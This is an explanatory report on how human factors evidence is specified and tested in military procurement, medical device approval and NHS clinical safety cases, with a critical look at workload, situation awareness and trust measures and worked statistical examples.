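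The requirements come in three types:

- A user requirement describes what people need to achieve, such as moving supplies without injuring anyone on the route.
- A system requirement describes how the equipment and its operator must perform, such as how quickly they can stop the vehicle.
- A process requirement describes how the supplier must work, such as testing each prototype with soldiers.

A supplier could meet every process requirement and still deliver a vehicle that soldiers can't stop in time, so the contract also needs testable system requirements.

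### How "easy to use" becomes a test

Someone in the army might ask for a remote control that is "easy to use". A supplier could claim to have met this requirement after a short demonstration to a few friendly officers, and the ministry would have few grounds to reject the product.

The UK Ministry of Defence advises project teams to make human factors requirements specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-bound. For each system requirement, the team must also agree on an owner, a priority and a way of proving compliance. The team sets a "threshold", which is the minimum level of performance, and an "objective", which is a better level that the ministry would like but can do without.

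The team first has to work out how much of the system's performance depends on the operator. Suppose the vehicle must stop within five seconds of a person walking into its path. The video takes half a second to reach the operator, the stop command takes half a second to reach the vehicle, and the brakes need two seconds. The operator therefore has two seconds to notice the person and press the button.

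| Part of the requirement | Testable version |
|---|---|
| User group | Logistics soldiers who match the target audience description and have completed the standard two-day course |
| Task | Notice a person in the vehicle's path and press the stop button |
| Conditions | At night, wearing gloves, in the second hour of a shift, with no warning that a person will appear |
| Pass mark | At least 27 of 30 soldiers press the button within two seconds (threshold) or one and a half seconds (objective) |
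| Proof | One scored run per soldier on a test track, with a dummy as the pedestrian |

The soldiers could pass this test by stopping the vehicle at every shadow, but then the supplies would never arrive. The contract therefore needs a second requirement that limits unnecessary stops.

As with the simulator tests in nuclear power, a small sample can let a poor design pass. If only 80% of all logistics soldiers could stop the vehicle in time, a sample of 30 would pass the test about 12% of the time. A small sample can also fail an adequate design, which matters in a contract because the supplier might have to pay for unnecessary changes. If exactly 90% of soldiers could stop in time, this would happen about 35% of the time. Requiring all 30 soldiers to succeed would protect the ministry better, but a design that works for 95% of soldiers would then fail nearly four times out of five. The two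 sides should agree on the pass mark before the trial, because afterwards each will prefer the one that favours it.

### Acceptance trials

The supplier normally runs the tests. A member of the UK Ministry of Defence's project team checks the test specifications in advance, watches the trials and makes sure the reports present the results fairly. The supplier then records the evidence against each requirement. The ministry expects the tests to become more realistic as the project goes on, from parts of the system in a laboratory to the finished system in operational conditions. In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2023) also requires frequent validation with end users under defined operational conditions.

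Failures found late are hard to correct because the design is mostly fixed by then. The supplier has to measure and justify the shortfall, and the ministry decides whether to accept it, change the design or relax another requirement. If operators of the supply vehicle need three seconds instead of two, the army could lower the vehicle's speed so it needs less time to brake. Sometimes the solution is to restrict who may use the equipment, for example when a cab is too small for tall drivers.

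An earlier UK Ministry of Defence policy, *JSP 886 Volume 7 Part 8.09* (2013), warned that reports and trials alone do not ensure compliance, which requires assurance. The 2024 policy also warns that if the ministry asks for too many reports, the supplier will spend its time producing worthless documents instead of useful analysis.

After the system enters service, the ministry is supposed to keep the register up to date and collect feedback from operators, maintainers and trainers. It accepts that ordinary use is a much harder test than any acceptance trial. It deals with disposal mostly during design, for instance by making sure workers can safely take the vehicle apart.

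### Where claims about people get lost

Human factors specialists contribute to the hazard analysis and the safety case, but they also write a separate report called the human factors integration case. The UK Ministry of Defence describes the safety case as one of several documents outside the specialists' immediate control, so they depend on the safety team to use their findings correctly. An older ministry standard, *Human Factors for Designers of Systems Part 3 Technical Guidance*, was meant to bring the two groups closer together, but it gave precedence to the safety standard wherever the two standards overlapped.

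The contract and the safety case may use different success rates for the operator. The contract for the supply vehicle requires 90% of soldiers to stop it in time, but the safety case might assume that operators succeed 99% of the time. If people step in front of the vehicle 100 times a year, the operator would fail to stop in time ten times at the contract's rate and once at the safety case's rate. The safety team could cite a pass in the supplier's acceptance trial as evidence for the 99% figure, although a trial with 30 soldiers can't support it.

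An assumption can also change without the safety team being told. Only significant entries move from the human factors register to the main project register, and the assumption that each operator supervises one vehicle may look too minor to pass on. If the army later gives each operator two vehicles to save staff, the stopping times from the trial no longer apply. British policy requires a review of the human factors parts of the safety case after a significant modification, but a new roster may not look like a modification. The ministry also acknowledges that the team managing equipment in service may have no human factors specialist.

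A simple precaution would be to give each safety claim about people the same reference number in the contract, the register and the safety case. Anyone changing one document could then at least see which others need checking.

### Evidence that projects apply the discipline

The American services have assessed their own needs. A joint working group, set up in 2012, concluded that they should:

- establish a shared body of knowledge
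- standardise best practice
- create certification and career paths for specialists
- provide tools for early analysis
- promote the discipline more actively

This suggests that practice was uneven about three decades after MANPRINT began. The Department of War gives no figures for how many programmes did the work or how it changed their designs. It expects benefits such as lower training costs and less maintenance time, but these are general claims by the department that promotes the discipline.

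The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges in its policy that many projects do not consider the user as part of the system. The person responsible for human factors in a project's early stages is unlikely to work on it full time and needs only an "awareness" level of knowledge, though the ministry would prefer more. The central policy team lacks the resources to help a project beyond an initial consultation.

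The ministry's measure of success is also weak. A project may claim to have achieved human factors integration once it meets seven goals, most of them about process, such as identifying risks and using established methods. A more informative measure would compare accident rates, training time or late design changes between projects that did the work thoroughly and those that did not, although projects differ so much that a fair comparison would be difficult.

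### Operators of AI-enabled systems

JSP 912 applies to AI-enabled equipment as to any other. It stresses that even "uninhabited" systems need people to operate, maintain and support them, and it lists the division of work between people and autonomous machines as a subject for analysis. The American human systems integration community also works on teams that combine people with AI.

Other policies deal with AI directly. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reissued in January 2023, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and interfaces that trained operators could readily understand. Britain's 2022 ethical principles for military AI call for the people concerned to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs. These aims are reasonable, but "appropriate" and "readily" are as hard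 to test as "easy to use". A project team still has to decide who must understand what, under which conditions, and how often they may get it wrong.

Procurement is also speeding up. Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* summarises a January 2026 US strategy that emphasises rapid experimentation with leading commercial AI models and the removal of "bureaucratic barriers". Fast experiments could help by putting prototypes in front of soldiers sooner, but they could also leave less time for early analysis and for trials with representative users.

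A military buyer has little influence over the design of a commercial model. For products bought off the shelf, the UK Ministry of Defence expects less design work but possibly more attention to personnel and training, because people may have to adapt to the product. It also notes that the design data needed for human factors tests may be unavailable, so the buyer may have to measure performance on the delivered product.

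A software update can change how the operator performs even if the screen and the stop button stay the same. Suppose the supply vehicle gets a new model that brakes for most pedestrians without help. The operator now sees far fewer emergencies and may react more slowly to those that remain. The army would have to repeat the stopping trial with the new model and include pedestrians that the model fails to detect.

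## How do medical device makers show that users can operate a device safely?

A nurse who wants an infusion pump to deliver 5 millilitres an hour may enter 50, and the patient then gets the drug at ten times the intended rate, even though the pump is working correctly. Regulators call this a use error, which is something a user does or fails to do that leads to an unexpected and potentially harmful result not caused solely by device failure. Makers look for use errors throughout the design process. Their main evidence is a test in which people similar to the intended users carry out the critical tasks on the finished device.

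### The standard and the American guidance

The international standard for this work, IEC 62366-1, was published in 2015 and amended in 2020. A maker that follows it keeps a usability engineering file that documents the whole process, including who will use the device and where, how its use could cause harm, and the plans and results of user tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises the standard, according to the consultancy Johner Institute, but also has its own guidance with slightly different terms. The final user test is a "summative evaluation" in the standard and "human factors validation testing" in the guidance.

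FDA released the current edition of its guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), in August. Research Collective, a consultancy, found new definitions and a revised section on documentation. The revision is the first in ten years and doesn't fundamentally change what the agency expects of user tests, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) by another consultancy, Emergo by UL. The method in the previous edition (2016) therefore still applies. FDA recommends this method, but a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

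### From intended users to critical tasks

Suppose a company designs a pump for strong painkillers, to be used by nurses in hospitals and by patients at home. The company first describes the users, the settings and the user interface, which includes the screen, packaging, labels, instructions and training. A patient at home may have weak hands or poor eyesight, and a nurse may be dealing with three other alarms.

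The company then goes through every task and asks what could go wrong. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, show the format that the FDA recommends for this use-related risk analysis. One task for the invented pump could look like this:

| Part of the analysis | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Enter the flow rate |
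| Possible use error | User misses the decimal point and enters 50 instead of 5.0 |
| Hazardous situation | The pump delivers the painkiller ten times too fast |
| Potential harm | The patient stops breathing |
| Severity | Highest on the company's scale |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk control | The pump rejects rates above a limit set for each drug |
| How the company will test the control | Simulated use with a prescription for 5.0 millilitres an hour |

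The format has no column for likelihood. The FDA considers the probability of a use error very difficult to determine, partly because many errors are discovered only when people try the device. Whether a task is critical depends only on the harm an error could cause, including compromised medical care. A rare task therefore still counts as critical if the harm is bad enough, whereas the scoring at the LPG depot could rank it lower.

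### Formative tests during design

While the design can still change, the company runs formative tests to find its weak points. In a cognitive walk-through, a participant goes through the task with a guide and explains their thinking. In a simulated-use test, the participant works more independently, for example with a manikin instead of a patient. The results of these tests don't carry over to the final design, and participants may be unusually careful or well trained.

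As on major hazard sites, design changes and protective measures such as interlocks take priority over instructions and training. To prevent the tenfold dose, a software limit is better than a warning in the manual, because the nurse may not have the manual at hand when setting the pump.

### The summative test

The final test uses the finished interface under conditions realistic enough to represent actual use. It includes all the critical tasks, and the company must define success for each one in advance.

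The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and more for some types of device. Professionals and lay people count as separate groups, so the invented pump needs at least 15 nurses and 15 patients or family carers. The company's employees should not take part, except in rare cases where only employees will use the device.

Several rules keep the test from making people look more capable than they are. Participants don't think aloud, because nobody does so in real use. They may have the manual if real users would, but the test leader must not tell them to read it. Their training must match what buyers will get, so they get none if most buyers will get none. If they are trained, the test must wait at least an hour, and sometimes a day or more, so that they forget some of what they learned.

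Observers record errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a mistake but corrects it before it could do harm. Interviews supplement these observations but cannot replace them, since a participant may make several errors without noticing any. Observation gives more direct evidence than the questionnaires that the SESAR simulations mainly relied on. The company asks open questions about things observers can't see, such as whether a nurse knows never to use a device in an oxygen-rich room.

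A simulation may still differ too much from real life. People who use a home dialysis machine well in a conference room may have trouble with it in a bedroom, so the guidance recommends testing under actual conditions when simulation is inadequate.

### Tracing errors to their causes

After the session, the interviewer asks participants how each observed error happened. The FDA gives a hypothetical example in which three participants start to purge an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. Observers can't tell why, but in the interviews the three say that the purge options on the screen confused them. Two others who made no error mention the same problem. The maker redesigns the screen and repeats the test, and nobody makes the mistake again.

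The same guidance has a longer list of hypothetical errors, including these:

| What the participant did | Cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a patient's weight in pounds | Participant couldn't tell that the device accepted only kilograms | Make the units more noticeable |
| Switched an alarm off permanently | Participant confused this control with the one that pauses the alarm | Add a confirmation step |
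| Ignored a warning that the device was overheating | Repeated false alarms | Reduce the false alarms |
| Swapped the containers of fresh and used dialysis fluid | Identical connectors | Connectors that make the swap impossible |
| Didn't check an expiry date | Participant didn't expect expired parts in a test | None, because the test caused the error |

The first error is easy to make and dangerous. A 70-kilogram patient weighs 154 pounds, so a device that treats 154 as kilograms would more than double any dose based on weight.

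### Why there is no pass rate

The FDA wants test results without any error that could cause serious harm and that a better design could prevent or reduce. It does not set a pass mark such as 90%. If 14 of 15 nurses set the invented pump correctly and one enters 50, the company has to find out why the error happened and whether it can change the pump, even though more than 90% of the nurses succeeded.

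Conversely, a device may still be acceptable even if several participants make the same error. In another hypothetical example, participants skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger to test their blood sugar. They have read the warning and know the risk of infection, but they never use a wipe at home. A new screen probably wouldn't change that, and the benefits of the meter outweigh the remaining risk.

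This approach depends heavily on judgement, and the maker has an interest in judging its own failures leniently. Some rules limit its discretion. It can't dismiss a serious error by promising more training or better instructions without data showing that they work, and it can't put off a feasible fix until the next version. If it blames many errors on the test, it may have to repeat the test under more realistic conditions.

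### What 15 participants can show

Suppose a fault in the screen would mislead 10% of users. Each participant has a 90% chance of avoiding it, so the chance that all 15 avoid it is 0.9^15, or about 21%. The test therefore reveals the fault at least once with a probability of about 79%. The same calculation gives the chance of seeing rarer and commoner faults:

| Share of users affected | 15 participants | 30 participants | 100 participants |
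|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 79% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If a design has ten separate faults that each affect 10% of users, a test with 15 participants will reveal about eight of the faults on average, but it will reveal all ten only about 10% of the time.

The opposite calculation starts from a perfect result. If none of the 15 participants fails, the true failure rate *p* could still be as high as the value at which 15 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

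*(1 − p)^15 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18*

If a test with 15 participants records no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to about 10% with 30 participants and about 3% with 100.

These figures assume that every user is equally likely to run into a fault and that running into one fault doesn't affect the chance of running into another. The FDA rejects both assumptions as unrealistic and doubts that anyone could derive the correct sample size for a particular device. It supports its minimum of 15 with a 2003 study by Faulkner, who tested software on 60 people and compared samples of different sizes. Samples of five people revealed 86% of the known problems on average but only 55% in the worst case. Samples of 15 revealed 97% on average and never less than 90%.

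Faulkner's results look better than the 79% above because most of the problems were probably common. The known problems also included only those that came up in the study, so a problem that none of the 60 participants encountered would not count as missed. The study is good evidence that 15 people find most common problems, at least in ordinary software, but weak evidence about rare, dangerous ones.

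Outsourced Pharma (2019) notes that neither the FDA nor the international standard requires a sample size calculation, and that specialists still debate whether usability tests find only the most frequent errors. If a pump has 100,000 home users, a fault that misleads 1% of them would affect 1,000 people, and a test with 15 participants would miss it 86% of the time. The test is good for finding common faults and their causes before the device goes on sale. It can't provide the error rate for a risk calculation, and the maker still needs reports from real use to find rarer faults.

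### What the maker sends to the regulator

The FDA has asked for human factors information in some applications for years, but makers didn't always know which devices needed a user test in the submission, according to Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*. A second guidance document, issued in May 2026 and in use since 1 August, sorts submissions into three categories. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, explains them with examples:

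- **Category 1** covers changes that don't affect the interface, users, uses, settings, training or labels. The maker sends a conclusion and a short summary.
- **Category 2** covers devices for which the maker can justify leaving out a new user test. An implanted pump with a larger reservoir qualifies because the programming stays the same. So does a new single-use lancet, which has critical tasks but is simple and similar to products already on the market.
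- **Category 3** requires a full report with a user test. The same implanted pump falls into it when the maker replaces a monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen.

The full report resembles a small safety case. It opens with the claim that the device is safe and effective for its intended users, uses and settings, then gives the evidence and discusses the remaining risk.

The categories determine what the maker sends to the FDA, not how it develops the device, and the FDA recommends keeping the human factors records in every case. The categories save work for both the maker and the FDA. But in the first two, the FDA normally relies on the maker's reasoning without seeing new test results, so it could miss a mistake in the list of critical tasks.

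### Two safety cases in the English NHS

A device maker can't know how every hospital will use its product. The English National Health Service (NHS) has two standards for health IT, such as electronic prescribing software, that divide the safety work between the manufacturer and the organisation that deploys the product. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to keep a clinical safety case for the product, and DCB0160 requires the deploying organisation to keep another for its own setting. Both must also keep a hazard log and appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer.

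If software sends prescriptions to the infusion pumps on a ward, the manufacturer can show that nurses read the dose correctly on its screen, but only the hospital can show that the night shift has enough trained nurses, that the barcode scanners work, and that staff know what to do when the network fails.

The arrangement works only if the two cases make consistent assumptions. For example, the manufacturer may assume that a nurse compares each dose with the patient's chart, while the hospital assumes that the software has made this check unnecessary. The hospital would have to include the manufacturer's assumption as a claim in its own safety case and show that nurses make the comparison.

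Neither standard ensures that this evidence is good. In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) criticised both the NHS standards and ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, for concentrating on technical matters and leaving out human factors.

### The SAM study of an autonomous infusion pump

Sujan and his co-authors were working on SAM, a project on the safety of autonomous infusion pumps, which a University of York programme supported. A human factors consultancy, NHS Digital and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital took part. They imagined a 68-year-old patient with diabetes and sepsis in intensive care. In their scenario, a pump scans the barcodes, starts the insulin without a final human check, and adjusts the flow in response to continuous blood sugar readings. Within set limits, it learns how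 much insulin this patient needs.

The team broke the present way of working into steps, predicted the errors at each step, and mapped how the work would change. An anaesthetist, a nurse and a pharmacist took part in the analysis, and the team interviewed ten other clinicians. They identified four challenges:

- **Handover.** The pump has to notice early that it is losing control of the blood sugar, and tell the right person what it has done and what it expects to happen.
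- **Variation in practice.** Nurses sometimes give an urgent drug first and get the written prescription afterwards. A pump that refuses to start without an electronic order would block this, so the team proposed a manual override with reminders to the doctor.
- **Automation bias.** After the pump has managed many patients well, a nurse may not notice that it is treating one with sepsis wrongly.
- **Supervision.** The nurse becomes the pump's supervisor as well as its user, and has to know how it can fail as well as how to load it.

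Nobody had built the pump, so the study identifies what a maker would have to prove without measuring how well nurses would do it.

An ordinary summative test would be a poor way to measure automation bias. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which people trained on the limits of an autonomous car still relied on it within a week, and spent most of their time reading or on their phones. Fifteen nurses trying a new pump in a test room will probably watch it closely, but they may not after six months without a problem. A maker could repeat the test with experienced users and include a case where the pump gives the wrong dose without an alarm.

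The project also interviewed 26 people: four patients, 13 hospital staff, five developers and four regulators. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that some participants assumed a technology must be safe if the hospital was using it. One patient attributed this to people's trust in the NHS. Interviews at a single hospital don't show how common this view is, but this kind of trust isn't calibrated, because it doesn't depend on how reliable the pump is.

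### Eight principles for healthcare AI

The UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) put together a broader list in 2021, with more than 30 contributors. CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* sets out eight principles, here with an example question for the insulin pump:

| Principle | Question for the pump |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Does the nurse still know how the patient is responding? |
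| Workload | Do extra alarms cancel out the time saved? |
| Automation bias | Would the nurse notice a wrong dose? |
| Explanation and trust | Can the nurse ask why the dose changed? |
| Human–AI teaming | Does the pump hand over clearly and in time? |
| Training | Do nurses keep practising manual control? |
| Relationships between staff and patients | Does the nurse spend less time at the bedside? |
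| Ethical issues | Does the pump work equally well for all groups of patients? |

The institute intended the list to start a conversation, so it has no tests or pass marks. The white paper also recommends explanations and training to counter automation bias, although Sujan and colleagues had found the evidence for such measures far from clear. In *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022) want funders and regulators to demand proof that human factors specialists helped design and evaluate healthcare AI.

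The CIEHF white paper uses a Google Health system to show why a good algorithm is not enough. The system detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists. When clinics in Thailand adopted it, poor lighting spoiled many photographs, and the system rejected some that human readers could still judge. Staff retook pictures, patients waited longer, and some patients went to specialists unnecessarily. A summative test in a well-lit room would probably not have revealed these problems, but a safety case prepared by each clinic might have.

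### AI in the FDA's guidance

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that makers tell users how well a model performs and what its limits are. The agency's human factors staff decline to define interface complexity, partly because they think features such as AI keep changing what counts as complex. They judge each device by its risks instead (FDA).

In one of the agency's examples, a maker improves the algorithm of software that detects lesions in the gut but leaves the screen, labels and training unchanged. This is a Category 1 change, so the maker needs to send only a short statement that human factors are unaffected. This approach could underestimate the effect of a model on its users.

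But doctors may search less carefully once the software gets better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old version flags 900 of 1,000 lesions and doctors find half of the other 100 themselves, so they miss 50. The new version flags 950. If doctors stay as careful as before, they find half of the remaining 50 and miss 25. If they come to rely on the software and find just one in five, they miss 40, only 10 fewer than with the old version. To find out whether this happens, the maker would have to test doctors who have used the new version for some time, on cases that include lesions it fails to flag.

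## What do workload, situation awareness and trust scores prove?

Many of the assessments described so far rely on scores for workload, situation awareness or trust. A project team can collect these from a dozen people in an afternoon, but the failure that worries the safety analyst may happen once in several years. The scores are therefore indirect evidence, and their value depends on whether people with good scores perform better.

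### Measuring workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland started from ratings of ten factors in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. According to NASA, the finished questionnaire has six scales, and the overall score is a weighted average of their ratings. To set the weights, people go through the 15 possible pairs of scales, listed in NASA's user guide, and choose the scale in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person chose it.

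An invented air traffic controller might give these answers after an hour of simulated traffic:

| Scale | Rating (0–100) | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Own performance (0 is perfect, 100 is failure) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
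| Total | | 15 | 940 |

The workload score is 940 ÷ 15, or about 63. Some researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which is 45 for the same answers. A controller who assumes that a high performance rating is good might enter 70 instead of 30, which would raise the weighted score to 68.

*Design Matters* (2025) reports that the visual design of the scales and the rounding of answers also affect the results, and that neither is standardised. *NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)*, a description of the method for air traffic simulations, replaces frustration with "emotional stress". Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, object to the arithmetic. Averaging the scales makes sense only if ten points of frustration represent as much workload as ten points of mental demand, which is hard to establish for private impressions.

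A questionnaire at the end of an hour also can't show which five minutes were too busy. Air traffic simulations therefore often use a shorter rating, Instantaneous Self-Assessment. Every two minutes or so, a prompt appears and the controller presses a button from one (underused) to five (overloaded). The ratings show peaks in workload, but a controller may be too busy to answer during a peak, so the team should look at missing answers as well as high ones.

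Two other methods do not depend on people's opinions. In the first, the participant does a second task alongside the main one, such as pressing a button at every beep. Slower presses suggest less spare capacity. EUROCONTROL/FAA describe air traffic controllers "shedding" secondary tasks when they get busy, so performance on the extra task may drop while the control of traffic still looks fine. The second method measures physiological signs, such as heart rate, sweating, pupil size or electrical activity in the brain. Researchers need to compare these with the same person's readings at rest, and movement, light and emotion also affect them.

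### Measuring situation awareness

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the test team freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and questions the participants. The team might ask a controller where an aircraft is, whether it is following its instructions, and which two aircraft will come too close to each other in the next five minutes. These questions test perception, understanding and foresight, and the team checks the answers against the true state of the simulation. If ten controllers answer the last question at four freezes each and get 31 of the 40 answers right, their score for foresight is 78%.

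The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves. In the short version, they rate three things from one to seven: the demands on their attention, the attention they had available (the "supply"), and their understanding of the situation. The formula is:

*SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)*

Suppose a controller rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4. The SART score is 5 − (6 − 4) = 3. A new tool then cuts demand to 3 and changes nothing else. The score doubles to 6, although the controller understands no more. A project that reports both lower workload and a better SART score may therefore be counting the same improvement twice.

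Like the participants interviewed after a device test, controllers can't report what they failed to notice, so a controller who has overlooked a conflict may still give a high rating.

### Measuring trust

In a trust questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements about a system. The Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, a common example, has 12 statements, some of them about suspicion, each rated from one to seven. The average rating doesn't show whether people's trust is calibrated. Testing that requires giving them both correct and incorrect advice and recording how they respond to each.

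Signal detection theory provides a way to score the result. Here the signal is a piece of wrong advice. A hit means rejecting wrong advice, and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice. The measure of how well people tell the two apart is:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, and 10% becomes −1.28. If people reject right advice as often as wrong advice, their d′ is zero, because they are not telling the two apart.

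Suppose three groups of controllers each judge 200 pieces of advice from a conflict tool, of which 40 are wrong.

| Group | Average trust (1–7) | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 16 of 160 (10%) | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 |
| B | 5.5 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 32 of 160 (20%) | 0 + 0.84 = 0.84 |
| C | 3.0 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 112 of 160 (70%) | 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 |

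Groups A and B report the same trust and accept the same amount of advice, 148 pieces out of 200, so neither measure distinguishes them. But group B lets through 20 errors and group A only four. Group C catches as many errors as group A, but only by rejecting most of the good advice, which would make the tool useless. A safety case should therefore report both rates as well as d′, since a missed conflict and an unnecessary check have very different consequences.

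The measure has limits too. It assumes that the impressions made by right and wrong advice follow bell curves of equal width. A hit rate of 100% gives an infinite d′, so analysts have to adjust perfect scores. The score also describes performance in a test where one piece of advice in five was wrong. If a real tool gives wrong advice once in 10,000 times, controllers will have far less reason to look for mistakes.

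### Do the measures agree?

A reliable instrument gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed, but the evidence that these instruments do so is patchy. Among nursing students, for example, the internal consistency of SAGAT questions ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect and researchers often want at least 0.7. Low consistency may partly reflect real differences in what the questions measure, since a nurse can know a patient's pulse without foreseeing what comes next, but it makes a single total score hard to interpret. The NASA-TLX is more internally consistent because its ratings tend to rise and fall together.

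*What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) reviews evidence that questionnaire ratings, secondary-task results and physiological signs often don't rise and fall together, as they should if workload were one thing. In one study, people's ratings and the readings from five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. In four sets of simulations, including nuclear control rooms and unmanned vehicles, harder tasks always raised the ratings and at least one physiological sign, but the pattern of signs differed each time. Sometimes a harder task moved a sign in the opposite direction from the one expected.

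Some of the disagreement between workload measures comes from poor measurement. Matthews and colleagues doubt that better instruments would remove it, because a person's impression of being busy, the body's response and the use of spare attention are different things. In one simulator study, drivers rated their effort lower when the lanes were wider, even though they drove much faster. A project therefore can't treat the measures as interchangeable. If a team collects five and reports only the most favourable, it will nearly always be able to show a good result.

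Most comparisons of SAGAT and SART also found no significant correlation between them, while SART scores correlate with workload and confidence. One would expect this from the SART formula and from people's inability to report what they have missed. A claim about situation awareness should therefore name the instrument, because a project could truthfully report good awareness on SART for controllers who do badly on SAGAT.

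### Do the scores predict performance?

If workload harms performance, people who report more of it should do worse. Matthews and colleagues list ten correlations between overall NASA-TLX workload scores and performance on demanding tasks. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that one quantity does not help to predict the other, so these should be negative. Only four were negative clearly enough to rule out chance, and the strongest was −0.35. Six of the ten are below.

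| Task | Participants | Measure of performance | Correlation with workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for a visual or other sensory signal, 36 minutes | 187 | Ability to tell signals from non-signals | −0.12 |
| Watching for a signal that requires thought, 36 minutes | 101 | Ability to tell signals from non-signals | −0.31 |
| Watching for a sensory signal, 12 minutes | 342 | d′ | −0.01 |
| Surveillance with a simulated unmanned ground vehicle | 150 | Changes detected | −0.23 |
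| The same surveillance task | 150 | Threats detected | −0.02 |
| Simulated driving while fatigued | 173 | Speed of response to a hazard | 0.02 |

The last two rows are the most worrying for a safety argument, since spotting a threat and reacting to a hazard are typical critical tasks. In both, the workload score did not help predict how well people performed. People's ratings of their own performance predicted it better, with a clear relationship in seven of the ten comparisons.

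Defenders of workload scores reasonably argue that a score that always matched performance would add no information. People often work harder to keep up their performance, so two air traffic controllers may separate traffic equally well while one is close to exhaustion. This justifies using workload as a warning sign, but not inferring good performance from a low score.

The results for situation awareness depend on how the reviewer counts. Endsley, the leading proponent of SAGAT, combined many earlier studies and found the measure highly sensitive. In 94% of the studies that used SAGAT as intended, it detected the difference the researchers expected, for instance between two displays. She also reported that SAGAT and similar measures predicted performance well.

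In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues found a serious flaw in the second result. Endsley had given a paper full marks for prediction if at least one of its correlations was statistically significant, and had averaged only the significant or nearly significant ones. The papers had a median of 24 participants. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so Endsley discarded most weaker results before calculating the average. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 reported correlations from 38 of the papers, the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

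A broader meta-analysis led by Bakdash (2021) covered 678 results from 77 papers and ten measures of situation awareness. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, and individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. If awareness and performance both follow bell curves, this average correlation means that about 58% of people with above-average awareness also perform above average, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. Bakdash concludes that an intervention that improves situation awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

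Later work has not overturned this. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 265 results from 87 studies and described the association between situation awareness and performance as moderate. Results from brain measurements are also mixed. In the experiment in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (2025), an index of electrical activity in the brain was related to situation awareness, while changes in blood oxygen in the brain predicted performance but did not correlate with awareness.

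These meta-analyses cover task performance, not accidents. Accidents in air traffic control and nuclear power are too rare for anyone to compare the questionnaire scores of crews who had one and crews who did not.

### Pass marks and test conditions

A safety argument often needs a threshold, which engineers sometimes call a redline, such as "workload stays below 60". A project may borrow the number from an earlier one, but whether a score passes can depend on how it is calculated. The invented controller above would exceed a limit of 60 with the weighted score and pass easily with the plain average. The limit also has to suit the task. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, tested whether pilots in a simulator need all six scales, since some may be less relevant there than in the air. Dropping a scale could change the average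 even if the mission stayed the same.

Matthews and colleagues describe what a proper redline would require. The questions must fit the task, people must answer without trying to look good, and the ratings must all measure the same thing. The scores must also predict performance and spare capacity, and using the limit must lead to better designs or fewer errors. They consider the evidence weak on whether the ratings measure one thing and whether people answer honestly. For example, a controller who wants more staff may rate a session as exhausting, and one who fears looking incompetent may call it comfortable.

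Situation awareness has no agreed limit either. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) reports that "maintaining or improving" it is a common requirement for systems under operational test, but that testers have no standard way to measure it. A contract should therefore name the instrument and the questions as well as the pass mark.

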